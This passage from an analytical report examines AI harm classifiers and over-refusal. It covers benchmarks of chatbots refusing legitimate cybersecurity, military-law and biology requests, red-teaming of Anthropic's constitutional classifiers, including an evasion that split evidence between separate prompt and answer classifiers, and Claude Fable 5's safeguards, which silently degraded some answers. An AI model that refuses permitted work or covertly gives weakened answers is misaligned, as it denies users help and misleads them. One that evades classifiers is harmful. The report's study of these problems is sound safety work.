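Llama Guard 3 flagged slightly fewer safe prompts than LR-Guard, but it missed 40 of the 200 unsafe ones, while LR-Guard missed 9. False positive rates of 3.2% and 4.8% differ by only four prompts, so the order of the first four guards on this measure means little. All four avoid most misreadings of this kind.

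The same version of LR-Guard did much worse on other collections of labelled prompts, flagging 5.3% of the safe prompts in ToxicChat, 9.1% in WildJailbreak and 40.1% in AEGIS2.0. A version trained on AEGIS2.0's own labels flagged only 16.5% of that dataset's safe prompts, so some of the 40.1% comes from a difference in labelling policy. The remaining flags could come from errors by LR-Guard, inconsistent labels or requests with an unclear purpose, and someone would have to read the flagged prompts to find out.

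LR-Guard's method works well for misread prompts such as the programmer's question, where the harmless interpretation fits the text far better than the harmful one. It can't resolve the administrator's question, because both interpretations fit the text equally well.

### Defenders in a cybersecurity competition

Benchmark authors usually decide from the text whether a prompt is harmless. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams have permission to work on live computer systems and must defend them against professional attackers. The students' purpose was therefore known from the circumstances rather than inferred from their prompts.

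The study examined refusals by three chatbots released in 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. No guard model computed a score or applied a threshold. The refusals show that the chatbots confused a request's vocabulary with its purpose. The same mistake can distort a harm score, but the refusals don't give a false positive rate for any filter.

| Conversations | Share refused |
|---|---|
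| All | 12.2% |
| With a security-sensitive term | 30.5% |
| Without such a term | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| With a security-sensitive term and a statement of authorisation | 50.0% |
| With a security-sensitive term only | 28.7% |

Conversations that contained any of eleven terms, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", were 2.72 times as likely to end in a refusal as those that contained none. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as semantically equivalent, but they compared different questions rather than two wordings of the same one. Someone who mentions a payload may also be asking for something riskier, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the word.

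The percentages also imply that only about 5% of the conversations, or roughly 120, contained one of the terms. About 37 of the 291 refusals came from these conversations, so most refusals occurred in conversations that contained none of the terms.

Campbell and colleagues found a similar result when they trained classifiers to predict the refusals. A classifier that used only the listed terms and statements of authorisation had an AUROC of 0.572, barely better than chance. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, reached 0.827. They conclude that the chatbots react to a general resemblance to harmful content. This is plausible, but embeddings also capture the subject and the type of task, so the result doesn't show why the text predicts refusals.

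Refusal rates varied widely by task:

| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Hardening a system means changing its settings to close weaknesses, so many of those refusals probably came from misreadings or overly broad rules. Requests for malware analysis are harder to judge because an explanation of how a malicious program survives a restart helps defenders remove it and attackers write malware that does the same. The purpose of some of these requests would be unclear to anyone who didn't know about the competition.

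The refusal rates are probably too high. The team detected refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, including warnings that something "could be used for" harm or is potentially dangerous, but a chatbot can write such a phrase and still help. When three authors checked 200 answers by hand, they counted 35% as refusals, while the phrase search counted 50%. Counting warnings as refusals could also inflate the difference between the groups, because a helpful answer about an exploit is more likely to contain a warning than a helpful answer about log files.

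Students who said they had permission, for example by mentioning the competition or their defending team, got more refusals. To test whether these statements caused the refusals, the researchers had a language model remove them from refused prompts and then resubmitted the prompts. The refusal rate on the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

Campbell and colleagues treat this as causal evidence, but repetition may explain part of the fall in refusals. If the team retried only the prompts that the chatbot had refused, the refusal rate could only go down, and a chatbot may answer an unchanged prompt on a second attempt. Retrying the refused prompts unchanged would have shown how much of the fall came from repetition. The fall amounts to about 11 of the roughly 135 conversations that contained a statement of authorisation. The most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for conversations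 with both a listed term and a statement of authorisation, appears to be based on only about ten conversations.

The study shows that chatbots refused people whose harmless purpose was well established. It includes only defenders, so it can't show whether the chatbots refused attackers more often. Questions from the competition's professional attackers would have made a good comparison, because they work on the same systems and use the same vocabulary.

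### Questions about lawful military conduct

Armed forces have to discuss violence to follow the rules that limit it. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) presents 519 multiple-choice questions based on US documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. One question is when a unit may attack a target if it expects 15 civilian deaths. The correct answer is that the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the unit must take feasible precautions.

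Of 21 chatbots, 15 refused no questions. The other six refused between 0.4% and 1.7% of the questions, which makes 33 refusals in almost 10,900 answers from all 21. Johns and colleagues counted every answer that didn't match one of the three options as a refusal, so the 33 may include other failures. They attribute some refusals to terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent", and suspect that questions about neutral countries triggered restrictions on political topics in one Chinese model.

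ARMOR 2025 tests whether chatbots mistake legitimate questions about the law for harmful ones. Anyone can have a legitimate reason to ask what the law allows, and the answer would be of little use to an attacker. The authors also reviewed the questions to avoid violent wording, so that safety filters wouldn't react to keywords. The low refusal rates therefore don't show how the chatbots would respond to a soldier's own description of a situation, or to a request to help plan an operation.

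### Biology and medicine

Researchers have found much higher refusal rates in biology. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three prompts about protein design for *RefusalBench*. The prompts in each set describe the same kind of task but differ in the target protein. One target is a human protein with no known biosecurity concern, one comes from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen, and one is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls.

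The team sent every prompt to 19 chatbots five times and found refusals in 20.0% of trials with the harmless targets, 33.6% with the middle group and 41.8% with the most dangerous. The averages hide huge differences between chatbots:

| Chatbot | Harmless target | Middle group | Most dangerous target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% |
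| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 91.9% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Refusals in the first column result from misreadings or overly broad rules, since a biologist could tell from the prompt that the target is harmless. Refusal rates varied greatly by type of task. The four Claude models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of a harmless protein, but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme.

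The last column is harder to interpret. Weidener and colleagues rank chatbots by subtracting the refusal rate for harmless targets from the rate for the most dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 comes first with 81.7 − 3.0 = 78.7 points, and Claude Opus 4.7 gets only 23.4. This ranking counts every refusal in the last column as a success. But these prompts also have a legitimate research setting, and someone who designs a protein that binds to a toxin may be developing a treatment. For that researcher, a refusal rate of 100% is a complete failure. The ranking measures how strongly a chatbot reacts to the target, but whether it should react that way depends on who is using it.

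Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) adapted 61 routine tasks from published research for *BioSecBench-Refusal*. They warn that these are not "perfectly safe" tasks that an ideal system would always accept. One is a request for small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. Refusing such a task means being stricter than the journals that published the research, and each developer has to decide whether that is justified.

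The benchmark also contains 46 invented tasks that look ordinary but conceal a hazard, usually in an attached data file. The team tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with concealed hazards. Nearly all the combinations refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones.

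Most refusals came from the provider's filter before the model had worked on the task. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself refused only 4%. This block rate is a closer measure of a prompt filter's errors than the refusals in the cybersecurity competition, although the companies didn't publish their scores or thresholds. The concealed hazards were designed to be difficult for such a filter, because the authors avoided alarming words and put the evidence somewhere else. The comparison shows that a filter can block alarming words and still miss the danger, but it doesn't show how often real attackers would hide the danger so well.

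Reading the attached data could expose some of these hazards. In another test, the team told the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable, and GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% before. The improvement is small and based on few tasks, because filters had blocked so many. Reading the data also solves only part of the problem, because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to produce a protein that the file identifies as a toxin.

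TurnGate's cybersecurity version blocked ten times as many benign chemistry conversations as the version trained on chemistry, so a better detector could avoid most of those errors.

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 17.4% of the exam questions in MedQA and 99.4% of the cases in RareBench, a test of rare disease diagnosis. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused none of the RareBench cases. A list of a patient's symptoms has an obvious medical use and hardly any harmful one, so the model or its filter seems to have misread these cases, but the study couldn't establish the cause.

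### What a stated purpose adds

Users can clarify an unclear request by explaining why they are making it. The shopkeeper does this by mentioning the shop, and the administrator could write that she has inherited the server. But a thief can claim to own a shop as easily as a real owner can.

A claim that anyone can make can still be useful if few liars make it. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot which shoplifting methods are common; 900 work in shops and 100 want to steal. At first the chatbot answers everyone. Of the shop workers, 540 mention their job, and 5 of the thieves falsely claim to work in a shop. Fewer than 1% of these 545 people are thieves, compared with 10% of everyone who asks.

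Now the operator decides to answer only people who say they work in a shop. The thieves learn of the rule, and all 100 start to make that claim. Of the honest workers, 810 mention their job and 90 don't think to. The chatbot answers 910 people, 11% of whom are thieves. The statement was good evidence before the operator relied on it, but now the rule stops none of the thieves and turns away 90 honest workers.

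A claim is evidence of harmful intent if people who mean harm make it more often than honest people do. About 6% of the conversations in the cybersecurity competition contained a statement of authorisation. If 30% of attackers made such a statement, it would multiply the odds that a user was an attacker by five. Campbell and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism for their results. False claims of authorisation are common in jailbreak attempts, so models may have learned to distrust such claims. The researchers also suggest that explaining a request may alert the model that it is sensitive.

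The distrust was plainly wrong in the students' case. Whether it is wrong in general depends on how often honest users and attackers make these claims, which can't be determined from the competition data because nobody in it was lying. Even justified suspicion would harm honest users, because they would get better results by leaving out true information.

A chatbot can also use a stated purpose, true or not, to judge what kind of answer the person needs. A shopkeeper needs to know which behaviour to watch for and where to place the mirrors. If the chatbot answers for a shopkeeper, a thief who claims to own a shop gets advice on prevention, which is less useful to him than a guide to stealing. The user is just as likely to be malicious, but the answer does less harm, and the decision whether to answer depends on both. This works less well for the administrator, because she and the intruder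 would use the same command to find unprotected services.

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) also bases the decision on the request rather than the person making it. It argues that refusing by topic is too crude for cybersecurity. It proposes judging prompts on several dimensions that affect whether an answer would help attackers or defenders more, and lets each operator choose how much risk to accept. An operator who uses the framework doesn't have to guess whether the administrator is telling the truth, but still has to accept that some answers will reach intruders.

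Chatbots differ in how much context affects their refusals. Weidener and colleagues tested four system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the conversation, on five models with 36 of their biology prompts. The refusal rates of the two Claude models varied by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed the statement that Claude Fable 5 was supporting a specialist physician, the model still refused 90.7% of the RareBench cases it had refused before. A user's explanation of their purpose may therefore have little effect on a filter, or it may change the decision of a model that can't verify it.

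None of these experiments measured how context changes people's judgements, because the annotators and experts who labelled the benchmarks judged each prompt or answer as it stood. A useful study would give the same requests to three groups of reviewers. One group would see only the text, another would also see an unverified statement of purpose, and a third would be told that the operator had confirmed the sender's job. If all three groups judged the programmer's question safe, a filter that flagged it would have misread it. The administrator's question might instead be judged differently depending on whether her job was confirmed, in which case a filter could not reach the same verdicts just by reading her message more accurately.

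## Harm classifiers in deployed systems

Anthropic runs harm classifiers alongside its Claude chatbots to keep them from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It has published refusal rates on live traffic for several versions, so outsiders can see how many users a deployed filter refuses and how the company benefits.

### Separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer

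Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the first design in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They generate the training data from a written policy called a "constitution", as HaloGuard later did. For chemical weapons, the forbidden entries include purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted ones include common medications and school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes prompts and answers for each entry, and other programs translate and rephrase them. The team then trains two classifiers on the results.

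The input classifier scores the conversation before Claude answers. The output classifier scores only the answer, as Claude writes it. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Users can therefore read the answer as it appears, which isn't possible with a monitor like TurnGate that waits for the full answer.

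The system can't undo a decision to stop, so training gradually replaces each estimate with the highest one so far. If the first three estimates are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, the third counts as 0.6. One brief spike in a harmless answer then counts as a mistake from that point to the end, so the classifier learns to give a high estimate only when it is confident.

The input classifier's instructions require it to flag any conversation in which the user tries to teach Claude a cipher, even if the hidden message has nothing to do with chemistry. A parent could trigger this rule by teaching Claude a secret alphabet invented for a treasure hunt. The rule is easy to apply because it doesn't require guessing the user's purpose, but it can deny help to people whose purpose is harmless.

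### Red teaming at a refusal rate of 44%

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype through HackerOne and estimates that 183 actively took part. They were asked to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to most or all questions in a field. The test had ten questions about CBRN weapons, and participants could earn up to $15,000 for a report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval from about 3,200 to 7,400.

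None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website. No company could sell such a system, so the result mainly shows how well classifiers can resist attack when false positives hardly matter.

The team then improved the training and reset the thresholds, choosing the combination that caught the most jailbreak attempts while keeping false positives on WildChat and OR-Bench under fixed limits.

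| Version | Subject | Refusals on Claude.ai | Test of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN weapons | About 44% | Red teamers attacked it directly |
| Improved version | CBRN weapons | About 1.74% | Sample of the prompts written against the prototype |
| Improved version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Automated jailbreak attempts |

The classifier version for chemical weapons blocked more than 95% of the automated attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. The refusal figure of 0.38 points comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 of them. Nobody had attacked either improved version directly when the paper appeared, and attackers who can adapt to a system usually succeed more often than those using a fixed list of prompts.

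### Refusals of chemistry questions

Most people who use Claude.ai don't ask about chemistry, so the average is a poor guide to what a chemist would experience. Sharma and colleagues therefore tested the chemical weapons classifiers on chemistry questions from three sources. The false positive rate was 1.50% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%.

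The GPQA result is the worrying one because it comes from a classifier that is supposed to recognise only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues think the classifiers lack the knowledge to interpret difficult chemistry. Their finding that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the exam questions at the same level of robustness supports this. A larger model wouldn't help if the questions were ambiguous, so most of these flags are probably errors in interpretation, and they affect the people most likely to need a detailed answer.

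### Reading the answer together with the prompt

A classifier that receives only Claude's answer can't determine whether "Yes, forty of them should be enough" refers to chairs for a wedding or canisters of poison gas, and one that receives only the prompt has to score it before Claude has answered. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers got past separate prompt and answer classifiers by making sure that neither received enough evidence on its own.

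Their replacement is an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt and then scores the answer in small batches of tokens as Claude writes it, each time considering the whole exchange so far. The team didn't need to train a new model because the existing input classifier also worked well on exchanges. But it is larger than the old output classifier and must process every answer, so the new system uses about 50% more compute.

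Red teamers tried to get this system and two later ones to answer eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues count a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets more than five of the questions answered with at least half the relevant detail that an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Compute cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Live traffic refused |
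|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had about half as many vulnerabilities per query as the separate classifiers, but the counts are very small. If the two systems were equally easy to break and every query had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about 25% of the time. The corresponding figure for the cascade with a probe is 15%. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and rewards for the later rounds.

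Other results also suggest that the exchange classifier is an improvement over the separate classifiers. People found four methods of getting answers to all eight questions against the separate classifiers, and needed 27 hours on average to find them. They found only one such method against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. There is also good reason to expect an improvement, since the exchange classifier has all the evidence that either separate classifier has, and more.

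No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for either cascade. Expert testers outside the programme found some for the first cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. A failed search by participants in such a programme is therefore weak evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

### A cheap first stage

Most requests have nothing to do with weapons, so having a large classifier read all of them wastes compute. In a cascade, a classifier that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to one that uses more. The first stage can raise many false alarms, because each one only adds some computing time and the user never notices it. In the first cascade, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage.

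The final system uses a probe as its first stage, which takes almost no compute to run. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, in which it recorded its decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of traffic, so more than 99% of the exchanges the probe flagged would have gone through.

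The probe has to score an answer before it is finished, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless introduction to fermentation, and one later turns to growing a dangerous organism. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared introduction towards 0.5, because half of the exchanges that begin this way are labelled harmful. To avoid this, the team gives each point in an exchange a training weight proportional to eᶻ, where z is the probe's logit averaged over 16 tokens. If z is −3 during the introduction and 2 in the later passage, the introduction gets less than 1% of the weight, so the probe can learn to treat it as harmless.

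For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the logits of the probe and the larger classifier:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the result is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or a harm score of about 0.33. Combining the two caught more attacks than using either alone. Two classifiers of the usual kind tended to rank jailbreak attempts similarly, while the probe's ranking differed more from theirs, so the probe and a classifier could each correct some of the other's mistakes.

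The probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did. These errors can lead to refusals because the probe contributes more than half of the final score. In a simple cascade they would matter little, since the second stage would make the final decision. Unlike its predecessor, the paper doesn't give refusal rates for chemistry questions.

### What the published rates can show

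The two refusal rates that Cunningham and colleagues compare measure different things. The 0.38% from 2025 is an increase in the share of conversations with a refusal, while their own 0.05% is a share of queries. Their measurements of live traffic give a fairer comparison, with the rate falling from 0.073% for the separate classifiers to 0.050% for the final system. The exchange classifier and the first cascade refused even less. The final system's main advantage is that it uses about 29 times less compute than the separate classifiers. The fortyfold reduction in the paper's abstract is relative to the exchange classifier, which uses more compute than the separate classifiers.

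At a refusal rate of 0.05%, most users would never have a prompt refused, but most of the refusals could still be wrong. That rate means 500 refusals per million prompts. If only 100 of those million prompts were malicious, as in the earlier example, at least 400 of the refusals would be of benign prompts. The real number of malicious prompts could be far lower for a subject as narrow as CBRN weapons.

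OpenAI also uses two stages for biology, as Cunningham and colleagues note. A fast classifier first checks whether the content is related to biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines the conversations that are. Anthropic's first stage instead looks for jailbreak attempts. Nearly every question from a biologist would reach OpenAI's second stage, but this is harmless as long as that stage can tell ordinary biology from dangerous requests.

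### The launch of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with much broader classifiers. Only selected partners had access to Claude Mythos 5, the same model without some of these safeguards. In its launch post, Anthropic says that it used to block a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons and was no longer certain that this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research and the models had become better at real scientific work.

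The new classifiers covered three areas. In cybersecurity, they were meant to catch offensive work in general and the exploitation of specific weaknesses. In biology and chemistry, they caught most requests of any kind. The third area was distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own model. A single request in such a campaign may be completely harmless because the harm comes from collecting many answers, so a harm score based on the content of one prompt would detect little.

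When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and the user received a notice. The administrator from the first section might have asked Fable 5 about unprotected services and received her answer from Opus. This fallback inconveniences a benign user much less than a refusal, if the older model can do the job. When false positives do less harm, a company can justify flagging more requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately made the classifiers stricter than would be ideal.

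The broad classifiers resisted attack. Participants in an external reward programme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another external partner reported that Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn cybersecurity requests the partner sent, with or without publicly known jailbreak techniques.

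According to Anthropic, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries that the earlier system would have refused, because a session counts if even one of its requests is flagged. For example, if every session had 20 requests and 5% of sessions had at least one flagged, the share of requests flagged could be anywhere from 0.25% (one request in each of those sessions) to 5% (all 20).

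The average also doesn't show who was affected. If 4% of sessions were about biology or chemistry and all of them ended in a fallback, Anthropic could still truthfully report a figure below 5%.

### Complaints and disrupted tests

Researchers and developers began to report false positives within hours. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), an Italian news report, describes the case of immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who said standard cancer terminology had triggered the safeguards. Some observers suspected the system also considered a user's past conversations and profile, but Anthropic hadn't published enough technical detail to settle this. If they were right, two people could get different results for the same words, and a user couldn't find out which part of their history or profile was responsible.

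Another safeguard, which limited Fable 5's help with building other advanced AI systems (for example, with training infrastructure), caused more anger. In these cases, Fable 5 gave worse answers without notifying users or visibly switching to another model. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would show users when this safeguard intervened. Without that notice, users may trust a deliberately weakened answer instead of rephrasing the question or using another product.

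The classifiers also disrupted independent tests of the model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also held back their private test questions because Anthropic now kept all prompts and answers for 30 days.

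Rerouting makes a test score hard to interpret. Suppose a test has 100 questions and the system reroutes 30 of them to Opus. If Fable 5 gets 90% of its 70 questions right and Opus gets 70% of its 30 right, the total is 63 + 21 = 84, which is the performance a customer would get. If the system refuses those 30 questions instead and the evaluator counts them as wrong, the total is 63. If the evaluator leaves them out, the score is 90%, but it measures the model's ability only on the remaining questions, which include less biology and cybersecurity.

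### Narrower safeguards for biology

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked" so that people in other fields could start using it weeks or months sooner than if the company had waited for a better classifier. The post announced a narrower classifier two months after the launch.

This probably explains why Fable 5 refused nearly all the rare disease cases in Okonkwo and colleagues' study. It explains less well why the model refused medical exam questions much less often, so the original classifier must have let many of those through.

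To narrow the classifier, Anthropic rewrote its constitution with detailed descriptions of benign uses, consulted experts, and generated new training data from the revised rules. Sharma and colleagues had already found that adding training examples based on rules for permitted content improved their classifiers' robustness by over 40%. This is probably because a classifier that recognises harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without flagging more of it.

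In Anthropic's own tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, so users should see far fewer of them when they ask about symptoms, lab results or biology homework. The post does not give the rates before or after the change. A drop from 4% of sessions to 0.6% and a drop from 1% to 0.15% are both 85% reductions, but the difference would matter to a hospital considering the model.

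The improvement is also uneven by design, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, now Claude Opus 5. Suppose there were 1,000 biology fallbacks before the update and 120 of them came from these fields. An 85% reduction would leave 150, including all 120 from these fields, so only users asking about other biology topics, such as cell division, would notice a change.

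Anthropic's post divides the blocked requests into clearly harmful ones, dual-use ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign. A classifier may correctly rate a request in the margin as probably harmless, but the company reroutes it anyway because a mistake could be catastrophic. These requests therefore don't quite fit the distinction between misread wording and unclear purpose. The update made the margin smaller.

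Anthropic gives much the same reason for blocking dual-use requests as the earlier analysis of identical prompts. Research on dangerous substances can lead to medicines, as when work on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash led to the drug captopril. Capable attackers know this and can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, so the classifier reroutes such requests no matter who sends them.

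Anthropic replaced the model on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 came with adjusted safety interventions and that Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences.

### A report from the hantavirus outbreak

In the most serious reported false positive, Claude's restrictions interfered with work by researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak, according to Digital Trends. The article, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, devotes one sentence to the incident and doesn't say which Claude model the researchers used, what they asked or how long the problem lasted.

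The dates are not enough to identify which model the researchers used. The cruise ship outbreak was well under way by May 11, when Axios' *Hantavirus response stokes questions about CDC* (2026) described the evacuation of 17 Americans. The CDC (2026) ended its response in the week of June 24. Fable 5 was available for only about the last two weeks of that period, so the researchers may well have used an earlier model with narrower classifiers.

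If the model was Fable 5, the broad biology classifier is the likely cause, and the August update might not have helped because virology still triggers a fallback. If it was an earlier model, even narrow safeguards interfered with an urgent, legitimate task.

The same investigation describes the opposite problem at OpenAI. Executives there were reluctant to have the models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public health workers and drug researchers depend on the answers. After an upgrade in the summer of 2025, hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and experts who later read some of the conversations judged parts of the information dangerously accurate. These reports don't establish what the users intended, but they show that a company with a looser filter still faces hard cases, because it has to answer for what the model told people.

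### Looking for errors with a second score

Anthropic's analysis tool Clio can help a developer find out where a classifier goes wrong without reading all of its users' conversations. It uses a language model to group similar conversations into clusters and rate how concerning they are on a scale from 1 to 5. Anthropic compared these ratings with the flags from its safety classifiers and found a correlation of 0.71 across clusters. This means that a linear relationship with one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50).

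Developers can use the clusters where Clio's ratings and the classifiers' flag rates disagree to decide where to look first for classifier errors. If the classifiers flag 8% of conversations in a cluster about fantasy games but Clio rates the cluster only 1, the classifiers are probably flagging harmless talk of swords and poison, and an employee can check a few examples. If Clio rates another cluster 4 and the classifiers flag almost nothing in it, they may be missing harmful requests.

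But Clio's rating also comes from a language model, so a correlation of 0.71 measures agreement between two automated judgements. If both models treat toxicology as suspicious, that cluster will have a high rating and many flags, so it will fit the trend and nobody will have a reason to examine it. This is a realistic worry because Cunningham and colleagues found that similar classifiers tend to rank the same exchanges alike. Averages over a cluster can also hide errors that cancel out, such as when the classifiers flag ten harmless conversations and miss ten harmful ones on the same subject.

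User complaints can reveal some errors that two models share. Unutmaz knew what he was working on when his cancer terminology triggered the safeguards, but neither a classifier nor Clio had that information. Complaints are a biased sample, because people with a large audience are more likely to get a response and malicious users can complain too. A company could get a more representative picture by randomly sampling users whose requests it reroutes and asking them what they were working on.

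## Evidence about the user, and rules that do not need intent

Asking rerouted users what they were working on would give a company information that its classifiers can't get from a prompt. The company can also gather evidence about users before it answers, from their account history or identity documents. Alternatively, it can write rules that treat the same request the same way for everyone, so it doesn't have to guess the user's purpose.

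### A score for the whole account

Anthropic's investigators score accounts as well as prompts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes the company's AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which is the sum of three components and ranges from 0 to 100.

| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's intent is, technical skill, information about known attackers, and attempts to evade detection |
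| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is (coding agents and programmatic access score highest) |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' assessment of the actual or potential consequences |

Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the risk is zero if any of them is zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead because they also want to notice cases where one component is missing. In their example, an inexperienced user experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. If the user scored 0 for threat, 32 for vulnerability and 18 for impact, multiplying would give 0, while adding, as ARiES does, would give 50.

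Someone who openly plans an attack but gets little help from the model might get 30, 12 and 8 points, which also add up to 50. The total is useful for deciding which cases to investigate, but it doesn't show which of these two users meant harm. For that, an investigator has to look at the threat component, and even that reflects more than intent. Claude grades technical skill from the account's prompts and tool use, so a penetration tester, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, would get points for being skilled.

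Guru and colleagues applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The average score was 46.8, but the 54 accounts that had used Claude for lateral movement (spreading from one compromised computer to others on the network) averaged 56.4. The number of different attack techniques mattered much less, with a correlation with the score of only 0.27. One espionage campaign got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. It stood out because its operators had built software that let Claude carry out much of the attack by itself.

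These results help investigators rank accounts they already consider malicious. They don't show how well ARiES separates attackers from legitimate users, because the dataset contains no legitimate users. Penetration testers also practise lateral movement, and some of them might score above 56. Anthropic could check this by scoring the accounts of testers whose employers had confirmed their work.

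### Five biology cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could also support biological weapons. The investigators had much more evidence than a single prompt. Depending on the case, it included grant applications, weeks of messages, institutional affiliations and how the users had connected to Claude. Anthropic still doesn't assert that any of the scientists intended harm.

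| Subject | Possible legitimate purpose | What concerned Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Vaccines and treatments | Plans to enhance the virus at a military institute, and a platform that hid its users' location and messages |
| Bird flu | Recognising dangerous natural variants early | Research on adaptation to mammals, a hidden location and an anonymous email address |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | Learning how to weaken a virus | Findings that could also help someone strengthen one, and access through a reseller |
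| Venoms | Painkillers and antidepressants | Some molecules with paralytic targets, a state-supported programme and a hidden location |
| Toxins | Mostly medical | Instructions to keep the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports |

In each case, Anthropic acted on a combination of sensitive work and concealment. Much concealment has a simpler explanation than harmful intent. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in some countries, so scientists there have to hide their location to use it for anything, including cancer research. If 2 of 100 such scientists work on weapons and all 100 hide their location, knowing that a scientist hides their location leaves the chance that they work on weapons at 2%. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

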